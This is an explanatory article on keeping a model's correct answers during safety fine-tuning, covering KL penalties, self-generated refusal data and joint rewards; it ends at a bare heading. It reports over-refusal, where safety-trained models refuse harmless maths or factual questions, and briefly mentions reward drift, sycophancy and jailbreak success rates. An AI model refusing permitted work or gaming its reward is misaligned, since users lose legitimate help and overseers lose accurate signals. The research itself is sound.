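# Preserving correct answers as a training target in safety fine-tuning

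## What safety fine-tuning changes, and how a target differs from a check

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The model acquires most of its knowledge of facts, arithmetic and programming languages during this pretraining, and later stages change how it behaves. Safety fine-tuning trains a finished model further to change a safety-relevant behaviour. For example, it may train the model to refuse to help with a crime, admit ignorance, keep a correct answer when a user disputes it, or stop relying on stereotypes.

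The same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, produce all of this behaviour. A training step that makes refusals more likely also changes weights that answers about history or chemistry depend on, and some of those answers can become wrong. Researchers call the resulting fall in accuracy or reasoning performance the safety tax, or alignment tax. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) regard this interference as one important source of the tax, along with others, including the choice of data, a badly specified objective, poorly calibrated refusals and benchmarks that react to small changes. The size of the tax also depends on how people train and test models, so the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) favours measuring safety and usefulness together over assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

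Developers usually train a model for the safety behaviour and test its accuracy afterwards. They can instead make preserving correct answers part of the training.

### Demonstrations, rewards and the reference model

In supervised fine-tuning, people or a stronger model write the desired responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. To train refusal, the data pair harmful requests with refusals. Each training step follows a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, a measure of error. If the data contain only harmful requests and refusals, the loss doesn't measure whether the model still answers correctly when asked for the boiling point of ethanol.

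Reinforcement learning works on responses that the model itself generates. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the score often comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human comparisons which responses people prefer. A verifiable reward comes from checking the output against a known answer, a program test or evidence. The older algorithm for this, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a further network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without it: the algorithm samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others,

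$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ the number of responses. With two right answers (reward 1) and two wrong ones (reward 0), the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1. When all four are right, there is no difference to learn from and the prompt leaves the reward gradient at zero. This matters for preservation, because a correctness reward under GRPO starts to pull only once the model has begun to get a question wrong some of the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model too, and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

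A reward is never a perfect measure of what people want, and a model under strong pressure to raise it can drift into text that scores well and is useless. Trainers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before the fine-tuning, the reference model, and charge for distance from it. In the form that *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses, training maximises the average of

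$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ the price of drift. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the name KL penalty. A response that has become eight times as probable as it was under the reference model costs about 2.08β.

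The penalty does not measure correctness, so it treats a shift of probability from a right answer to a wrong one the same as an equal shift the other way. It also resists the change in behaviour that safety training is meant to produce. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) omit the penalty from their method because it pulls the model back towards a reference that they consider unsafe.

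### Three ways to lose a correct answer

Grounded accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, counting only questions where a reference answer, a test or a supplied document settles what is correct. It excludes questions of taste or political judgement. Suppose a model used to answer "plutonium" when asked which element has the symbol Pu. After safety training, it might answer "polonium", which is wrong. It might refuse because the question resembles one about nuclear weapons. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. Or it might reply "I don't know", which is called abstention. An ordinary accuracy test scores all three replies as zero.

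The remedies differ, though, since a model that refuses or abstains may still have the answer. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures what a model can do under ideal prompting separately from what it does by default, and counts refusals on harmless arithmetic problems as default behavior. A model that answers wrongly may also still have the knowledge, if the new training has only made it harder to bring out with the same prompt. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) raises this possibility about its own measurements.

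Abstention can hide much of what a model knows. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the six-billion-parameter model trained with PPO gave a true reply 92.8% of the time, against 41.4% for GPT-3 of the same size. But its replies were both true and informative only 18.7% of the time, slightly below GPT-3's 21.2%. Under a plain question-and-answer prompt, the same trained model gave true and informative replies 57.4% of the time, so it could evidently answer far more questions than it did when invited to abstain. Forced-answer accuracy, which is accuracy when the model must give its best guess, is meant to expose this gap.

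Abstention is sometimes correct. Some reading-comprehension tests contain questions that the supplied passage does not answer, and the correct reply to those questions is "not in the background".

### A worked example with 1,000 questions

A model answers 1,000 questions before and after safety fine-tuning. It gets 800 right before training. After training, it gets 60 of those wrong and 50 of the other 200 right.

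| | Right after | Not right after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Not right before | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 80.0% to 79.0%, which most developers would call no change, but the model no longer answers correctly about one in thirteen of the questions it used to get right. The preservation rate, the share of previously correct answers that are still correct, is 740 out of 800, or 92.5%.

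Whether this matters depends on whether one correct answer can stand in for another. Perhaps it can when the test is a sample of interchangeable arithmetic problems. Harmon and colleagues argue that facts are different, because a user who needs one president's name isn't helped if the model has learned another's. They therefore count losses and gains item by item, which in the example gives 6% forgetting and 5% gain as shares of all questions. They also correct for lucky guesses. With four options per question, 200 wrong answers imply about 67 lucky guesses beforehand. At the later error rate of 21%, about 14 of those would turn wrong by chance alone, leaving 46 of the 60 losses to explain.

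The pattern is common outside safety training. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of items that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), fine-tuning Qwen-2-7B lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 46.2% to 39.7%. Of all items, 9.1% went from right to wrong, which gives a preservation rate of about 80%.

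Compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, gives clearer examples because it is meant to leave the model's behavior unchanged. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that accuracy differed by 2% or less in most cases, while 5% or more of the answers changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 evaluations of compressed models and found 145 with exactly the same accuracy as the original, but individual answers had changed in 128 of them. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 items, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 17.17% went from wrong to right.

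Formal definitions of the tax have the same problem. Sun, Zhang and colleagues define it as the reference model's score minus the new model's. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the drop in expected correctness reward, or zero if the reward rises. By either definition, the tax would be zero for a model that lost 60 correct answers and gained 60 others.

### Checking afterwards

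An after-the-fact check measures the accuracy of a trained checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights. The developer trains for safety, saves several checkpoints from one or more training runs, tests each, and keeps one or rejects them all. The test does not affect the training.

Checking checkpoints for correct answers passes very little information about those answers into the final weights. Picking one checkpoint out of eight conveys at most three bits, whereas a gradient computed from correct answers supplies a number for every weight at every step. The developer can also pick only from the checkpoints that training produced. If every checkpoint that refuses reliably has also lost chemistry knowledge, the developer can detect the loss but can't avoid it by choosing a different one. The check also misses any loss that the test doesn't cover. For example, after Thede and colleagues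 trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model further on legal data, it scored 0.4% higher than before on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark, but 16.4% lower on multilingual robustness.

A check is useful because it is independent of training. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the general point with two people looking for a French speaker. One asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first who can do it does speak French. The other, Bob, puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a certain sentence in French, and gets the first passer-by who looks the sentence up. Test questions used in training have the same weakness as Bob's sentence, because a model can learn those answers and lose others like them. Another post there, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that what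 a developer can still measure later depends on which measures the developer leaves out of training. A preservation target therefore still needs a check on questions that played no part in the target.

### Three kinds of preservation target

A preservation target is a term, constraint or projection in the training procedure that is used to preserve correct answers. Accuracy has no useful gradient because it jumps when an answer flips from right to wrong, and running whole benchmarks at every step would take too much compute. Trainers therefore use a smoother substitute, such as the probability the model gives to a correct answer, or they reward correct sampled answers and use reinforcement learning to estimate the gradient. The target preserves accuracy only to the extent that accuracy moves with the substitute.

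**A weighted sum.** Write $S(\theta)$ for the safety score of a model with weights $\theta$ and $A(\theta)$ for its accuracy, or the substitute. Training maximises

$$S(\theta) + \lambda A(\theta)$$

and every step combines both gradients, so examples of correct answers pull on the weights throughout. The weight $\lambda$ works as an exchange rate. At $\lambda = 2$, with both scores in points, training will give up a point of accuracy whenever it buys more than two points of safety, and will go on doing so as long as such bargains are available. Nothing limits the total loss. Niu and colleagues describe most earlier work on the safety tax as a balancing of two objectives in this manner, and object that it leaves the conflict between them in place.

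**A constraint.** Here the developer states the largest acceptable loss beforehand:

$$\max_\theta\; S(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(\theta) \ge A(\theta_{\text{ref}}) - \epsilon$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy floor, which is the reference model's accuracy minus a tolerance $\epsilon$. While the model's accuracy is above the floor, the constraint has no effect on safety training. At the floor, training gives correct answers as much weight as needed to keep accuracy from falling further, usually through a multiplier that grows while accuracy is too low. In principle, no gain in safety can justify falling below the floor. But a floor on average accuracy doesn't constrain which questions the model answers correctly. With a reference accuracy of 80% and a tolerance of one point, the model in the 1,000-question example passes even though it lost 60 correct answers.

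The developer can also leave the safety objective unchanged and edit each step before applying it. A small step $\Delta\theta$ changes the loss on a set of general questions by roughly the inner product $\langle g, \Delta\theta \rangle$, where $g$ is the gradient of that loss. If the trainer subtracts the part of the safety step that lies along $g$, the inner product becomes zero and the loss stays the same to first order. This projection uses the general questions only to decide what to remove from the step. It doesn't train the model toward correct answers, so projection alone does not restore an answer that earlier steps have already destroyed.

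The approximation holds for small steps and for the questions used to compute $g$, and Sun and colleagues, who use this projection, say they offer no global guarantee. Niu and colleagues instead derive the forbidden directions from the model's internal activations on general text. Their method does not use reference answers, so it protects responses that were already wrong as much as correct ones. These approaches can also be combined. *SAVeR²* removes any part of the safety gradient that opposes the correctness gradient, then adds the two gradients, as in a weighted sum.

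### The InstructGPT precedent

An early and influential preservation target came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and rank model outputs to train a reward model, then trained further using PPO with a KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues found that the resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including SQuADv2 and DROP, which ask questions about a supplied passage. They called this an "alignment tax" and worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use more capable but less aligned models. The training put helpfulness ahead of refusal, so it was not safety fine-tuning in the narrow sense, but it faced the same difficulty.

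Their remedy was to mix in pretraining. To the objective with the KL penalty they added the term

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

which rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text from its original training data. They set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and $\beta$ to 0.02, and used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time. In the terms above this is a weighted sum, with the probability of ordinary text as the substitute for accuracy. They called the variant PPO-ptx. The scores below are F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, for the models with 175 billion parameters. "Few-shot" means that the prompt contained worked examples, "zero-shot" that it did not.

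| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |

With worked examples in the prompt, the pretraining term recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and most of it on DROP. Without them, it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP, and supervised fine-tuning alone had already caused most of that loss. Format may explain some of the gap between the two settings, since worked examples show the model how short an answer should be. PPO-ptx scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. All of these results are averages, so they can't be used to calculate a preservation rate.

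Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, a stronger KL penalty. On their smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, they turned off the pretraining term and raised the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, in stages to 2.0, a hundred times its normal value. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover.

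## Keeping the model close to its own earlier outputs

### Accuracy lost without protection

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what plain safety fine-tuning does to large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The main model tested was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training a chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, on worked reasoning. That training had raised the model's accuracy but also made it far more likely to give harmful answers.

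Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned all of the model's weights in five passes over 1,000 safety examples, with no loss term to protect accuracy. They tried two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs each harmful question with a short stock thought and a refusal. SafeChain, an earlier dataset, has long chains of reasoning from a DeepSeek-R1 model. They tested accuracy on AIME24 (30 competition math problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 math problems). The last column below gives the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer. All figures are percentages.

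| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |

Average accuracy fell by 7.09 points with SafeChain and by 30.91 with DirectRefusal, which left the model less accurate than before its reasoning training. On MATH500, the model solved 458 of the 500 problems before DirectRefusal and 244 after, so it kept at most 53% of its correct answers. The evidence for the SafeChain loss is weaker, because three AIME24 problems account for almost half of the 7.09 points.

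The result held, unevenly, for two other reasoning models with the same base. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. With SafeChain, LIMO-32B's score fell by eight points and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one point with SafeChain but still gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the harmful prompts.

### Safety examples in another model's words

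Huang and colleagues conjectured that the DeepSeek model lost little accuracy because SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model and was therefore already close to what the model being trained would write itself. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a method on this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They argue that safety examples from another model, or in another style, pull the trained model away from its own way of reasoning and so lower its accuracy.

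Fine-tuning a model on refusals it might have phrased itself may change its other behavior less than fine-tuning on another model's refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives it. The gradient on that token's score has size $1 - p$, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.95 for a token with probability 0.05. In a refusal that the model might have phrased itself, most tokens have small gradients, and the training acts mainly at the few points where refusing departs from complying. A refusal written by another model also trains the model toward that other model's vocabulary, sentence length and habits of reasoning, which have nothing to do with safety.

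*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability a model gives each token, to measure how close safety examples were to the model's own outputs. For Qwen3-1.7B, examples the model had written itself had a perplexity of 1.55, which is a typical probability of about 0.65 per token. STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples with reasoning from a larger model, had a perplexity of 7.35, or a probability of about 0.14.

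### Rewriting the safety data

Xie and colleagues' remedy, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), changes the safety training data but keeps ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Before training, the model itself rewrites each example's reasoning, prompted to "express this reasoning in your own words", and separately rewrites the final answer. A filter replaces a rewrite with the original text if it exceeds 5,000 tokens or if the model comments on the task instead of doing it.

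They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model, with three safety datasets: DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, whose examples include an explicit judgment of whether the request is harmful. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% accuracy across GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MMLU-Pro, and gave safe replies to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

| Safety data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, DGR | Safe replies, original data | Safe replies, DGR |
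|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

DGR recovered 30 points of accuracy with DirectRefusal and 21 with R1-ACT, with little or no loss of safety, but only 3 points with STAR-1. Even in the best case, the model stayed nine points below its starting accuracy. Similarly, when s1.1-32B was trained on DirectRefusal, its average accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data, but only to 60.1% with DGR.

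It is hard to tell how much of this is lost reasoning. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the model refused none before training and about half after training on the original DirectRefusal data. Its answers to MATH500 also shared little wording with those it gave before training, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the stock refusal phrases it kept repeating. If they are right, the model was refusing mathematics problems. Some MMLU-Pro scores also suggest that many replies contained no usable answer. After R1-ACT, for example, the model scored 4.3%, well below what guessing among ten options would give. Xie and colleagues do not report forced-answer accuracy, which would show how much reasoning was lost.

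Their evidence for the cause comes from two experiments with DirectRefusal. In the first, as they added up to 600 original examples, the answers to MATH500 became less similar to the untrained model's and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In the second, they kept the total at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from none to all, which increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The second experiment shows that rewriting helps, but the correlation between similarity and accuracy is weaker evidence, because a refusal is both dissimilar and wrong whatever caused it. Both experiments also seem to include a run on 600 original examples, which scored 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other, so results may vary a lot between runs.

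### Refusals the model writes itself

DGR still starts from refusals from another source, whereas ThinkSafe, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses the model's own. A model that complies with harmful requests rarely produces refusals to learn from, so they add an instruction before each harmful prompt stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. Harmless prompts go in unchanged. A classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, filters out unsafe replies, and the model then trains on the remaining replies paired with the original prompts, without the added instruction. On-policy consistency training, a method for reducing sycophancy, also relies on the model's own outputs.

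Lee and colleagues prove that this kind of filtering changes the reference model's distribution over replies as little as possible. Removing the rejected replies gives the distribution closest to the original in KL divergence, among all distributions over accepted replies. They also bound the effect on accuracy. If the filter accepts 98% of the model's replies to a harmless prompt, the expected accuracy of the accepted replies can differ from the original by at most two percentage points. The bound covers only the training examples, and imperfect training on them can reduce accuracy further. Because the classifier checks only safety, wrong answers to harmless questions also become training data.

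The experiments covered seven models and used the same prompts as SafeChain. Reasoning accuracy is the average score on AIME24, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA. The "unsafe score" is the average of three harmful-answer rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy before | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal | After ThinkSafe | Unsafe score, before → ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
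| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.95 | 39.86 | 40.62 | 43.97 | 48.22 → 29.65 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.87 | 60.93 | 63.98 | 64.39 | 35.27 → 17.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.47 | 73.93 | 74.29 | 77.18 | 22.58 → 5.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.08 | 78.68 | 77.98 | 78.42 | 19.57 → 4.50 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.77 | 53.54 | 52.87 | 57.30 | 50.24 → 42.20 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 69.18 | 69.30 | 67.64 | 69.61 | 43.73 → 29.46 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.68 | 64.07 | 62.94 | 67.57 | 39.11 → 19.09 |

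With ThinkSafe, four models gained average accuracy and none lost as much as a point. The largest gain was on R1-Distill-1.5B and came mostly from the 30 problems of AIME24. ThinkSafe improved that model's safety only modestly. STAR-1, a baseline, made R1-Distill-8B safer than ThinkSafe did (13.59 against 19.09, where lower is safer) but lowered the model's accuracy by about three points.

The best evidence for the distribution-shift account comes from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues had two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, write safety data by the ThinkSafe procedure, then trained each on the other's data. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on R1-Distill-1.5B's data, compared with half a point when trained on its own. Imitation of a weaker reasoner can't fully explain this loss, because Qwen3-1.7B ended at about 42%, well below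 R1-Distill-1.5B's 53.8%.

The added instruction was necessary. Lee and colleagues tried leaving it out, drawing five replies per prompt and keeping a prompt only if all five were safe. Qwen3-8B became no safer (21.3 after training, 19.6 before). A prompt that the model handles safely half of the time passes this filter about 3% of the time, so the training data consisted almost entirely of prompts the model already handled safely. The method also assumes that the model can already recognise harm, which may not be true of a model with no previous safety training.

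### A new reasoning structure, tested with documents

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a change to how the model reasons that is intended to be small. Reasoning models typically restate the problem and then solve it. The paper's method adds a step between the two, in which the model writes one sentence on whether the request is harmful. The model then either stops or goes on to solve the problem. The paper's dataset, AltTrain-1K, has about 900 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones.

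They kept the opening restatement because they expected that dropping it would take the model too far from its usual pattern. Without the restatement, reasoning accuracy was 3.5 points lower on an 8-billion-parameter model but one point higher on a 7-billion-parameter one. After training with the restatement, the 7-billion model complied with 14.3% of harmful requests, down from 82.2%, but its average accuracy on mathematics and programming fell from 72.6% to 69.5%. Average accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly for four other DeepSeek models, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

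In and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of whether models still answer correctly from supplied documents after safety training. They took 100 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, retrieved the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each, and checked whether the models answered correctly. Averaged over seven models, accuracy was 71.7% before training, 72.0% after AltTrain and 73.9% after SafeChain.

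| Model | Before | After AltTrain | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 54 | 48 | 53 |
| R1-7B | 73 | 73 | 71 |
| R1-8B | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| R1-14B | 80 | 79 | 80 |
| R1-32B | 79 | 82 | 83 |
| s1.1-3B | 66 | 68 | 71 |
| s1.1-14B | 74 | 78 | 83 |

The averages are reassuring, but 100 questions is a small sample. At 54% accuracy the standard error is about five points, so the smallest model's six-point drop could be due to chance, and so could most of the gains. If the drop is real, over-refusal might explain part of it, because after AltTrain that model refused 69.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest.

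The data mix strongly affected over-refusal. With no harmless prompts among the 1,000 training examples, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 84.4% of the XSTest questions. With 500 harmless prompts, it refused 2% but complied with 73.4% of harmful requests, so the safety training had almost no effect. With a larger set of 3,000 examples, over-refusal was 2.4%, compliance with harmful requests was 10.4%, and reasoning accuracy was 70.5%.

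### Changing fewer weights

DirectRefusal did far less damage in Lee and colleagues' experiments than in Huang and colleagues' study. It lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 0.2 points and raised Qwen3-8B's by 1.9. A likely reason is that Lee and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices, called adapters, that add a correction to them. In and colleagues also used adapters, and in their tests DirectRefusal lowered the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average by only 0.3 points. The same model lost 15 points on GPQA when Huang and colleagues updated all the weights, though the comparison is rough because the tests differ. Adapters don't always prevent large losses. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost almost 17 points after DirectRefusal, mostly in programming.

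Xie and colleagues tried both approaches on s1.1-7B. With adapters and DGR data, the model gave safe replies 98.7% of the time and reached 59.2% accuracy, slightly higher than before training. With adapters and the original DirectRefusal data, neither its safety nor its accuracy changed. The second result is odd because In and colleagues obtained refusals from the same data with similar adapter settings. It needs repeating before anyone concludes that adapters only work with rewritten data.

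### What a KL penalty does to the odds

A KL penalty puts closeness into the training objective itself. For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

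where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Put this into the objective, and the reference model cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, and *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier.

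Training to the optimum therefore multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. For any two outputs $a$ and $b$, the scale factor drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds don't change. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, even if the second best is only slightly worse. A filter like ThinkSafe's is the opposite kind of extreme case, in which rejected outputs drop to zero probability and the rest keep their odds.

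If a model is asked which element has the symbol Pu, the safety model that supplies the reward might give 1 to a refusal, because the topic is nuclear, and 0 to any answer.

| Reply | Reference model | Optimum at β = 2 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plutonium" | 60% | 56% | 37% |
| "Polonium" | 30% | 28% | 18% |
| Refusal | 10% | 15% | 45% |

The right answer stays twice as likely as the wrong one in every column. If forced answers followed the same odds, forced-answer accuracy would not change, even though ordinary accuracy falls from 60% to 37% at the weaker penalty. A KL penalty preserves wrong answers as well as right ones. If the reference model had made "polonium" twice as likely as the right answer, the optimum would too.

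The same formula shows that a strong penalty can keep the model from learning to refuse harmful requests. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 1% of the time. Refusing earns a reward of 1, and complying earns 0. At β = 2, the optimum refuses 1.6% of the time. To reach 99%, the odds of refusing must grow 9,801-fold, which requires β of about 0.11. At that value, small errors in the reward can change which answer is more likely. If the safety model rates "polonium" just 0.1 above "plutonium", the odds shift toward "polonium" by a factor of 2.5, and the wrong answer becomes the more likely one.

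The derivation also treats each prompt separately and assumes that the model can represent any distribution. Real networks share weights across prompts, and the trainer computes the penalty only on training prompts. If those are all harmful requests, the penalty does not directly limit drift in answers about chemistry. This may partly explain why a hundredfold stronger penalty did not fully restore InstructGPT's reading-comprehension scores.

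### Penalties in practice

In a variant of ThinkSafe for Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss on harmless prompts with a penalty on KL divergence from the reference model, computed over the whole vocabulary at each token of text that the reference model had written. Reasoning accuracy rose from 43.97% to 45.5%, above the 44.95% before any safety training, and the unsafe score fell from 29.65 to 26.4. GRPO, with a reward for safety and format but not correctness, reached 45.7% accuracy and an unsafe score of 37.0, and took 21.3 hours compared with 3.45. These results come from one small model, where the penalty probably improved both measures because it applied only to prompts on which no change of behavior was wanted.

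Two more studies examine the reverse problem of preserving a model's safety while training it for a capability. They provide some evidence about penalties in general, but neither shows that a model keeps its correct answers through safety training.

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives on the same data, including plain supervised fine-tuning, DPO and supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and other tasks, then tried to break its refusals with five standard jailbreak prompts. Up to 50,000 training tokens, the objectives hardly differed in safety. They report that from about 200,000 tokens, attack success rates rose fastest under supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and more slowly under the KL penalty, which also produced smaller capability gains. ORPO, which adds a term contrasting safe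 with unsafe answers, had the lowest attack success rate, 8.7% at 800,000 tokens, with 60.0% accuracy on GSM8K. Inoculation prompting explicitly requests bad behavior in some training prompts so that the model associates that behavior with the request. It had an attack success rate of 9.3% and GSM8K accuracy of 73.5%.

The case for the KL penalty is weaker than that account suggests. Averaged over all training budgets on GSM8K, attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time against the KL-trained models, the highest rate of the six methods, and 8.5% against plain supervised fine-tuning. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.001. The KL penalty did better on questionnaires that probe for narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic answers, where scores for the KL-trained and ORPO-trained models did not change significantly at any budget.

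Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using a small set of alignment examples in *Selective Generalization*. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice, which tends to make a model behave badly on other subjects too, and used about 300 examples of good conduct to try to prevent that spread. Mixing these examples into the training data did not help. Giving them more weight did, but it reduced performance on the medical task. A KL penalty computed on the same examples gave a better trade-off, as did DPO, though no method eliminated it. In a second experiment, on sycophancy, the KL penalty again looked promising and gradient projection looked best, but the error bars over six training runs were wide.

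Whether a penalty or a set of examples protects a model's answers seems to depend on how closely its prompts resemble the questions at risk. In the sycophancy experiment, the model was trained on greatest common divisor problems, and only alignment examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on such problems. Azarbal and colleagues also built a toy task in which a small model, Gemma-2b-it, learned to assign colours to points according to a trigger word. When they retrained it with changed colours for one category of words, its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples with a single word from another category restored the answers for that word but, in most cases, for little else. If safety training behaves the same way, a trainer who wants to keep a model's chemistry answers would have to include chemistry questions in the prompts used for the penalty.

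## Rewarding correct answers during safety training

A KL penalty holds wrong answers in place along with right ones. A trainer who has reference answers can instead reward the model for answering correctly while it learns to be safe. This joint reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from a shuffled pool of safety prompts and questions with known answers.
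2. The model writes one or more responses to each prompt.
3. A program compares the answers to ordinary questions with the answer key. A safety judge, usually another language model, grades the responses to safety prompts.
4. The algorithm works out which responses did better than expected, and one update to the weights combines the gradients from both kinds of prompt.

Training rewards the response to each prompt for either safety or accuracy, but not both. Both rewards update the same model weights, so the overall objective is a weighted sum of safety and accuracy.

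### SafeSearch

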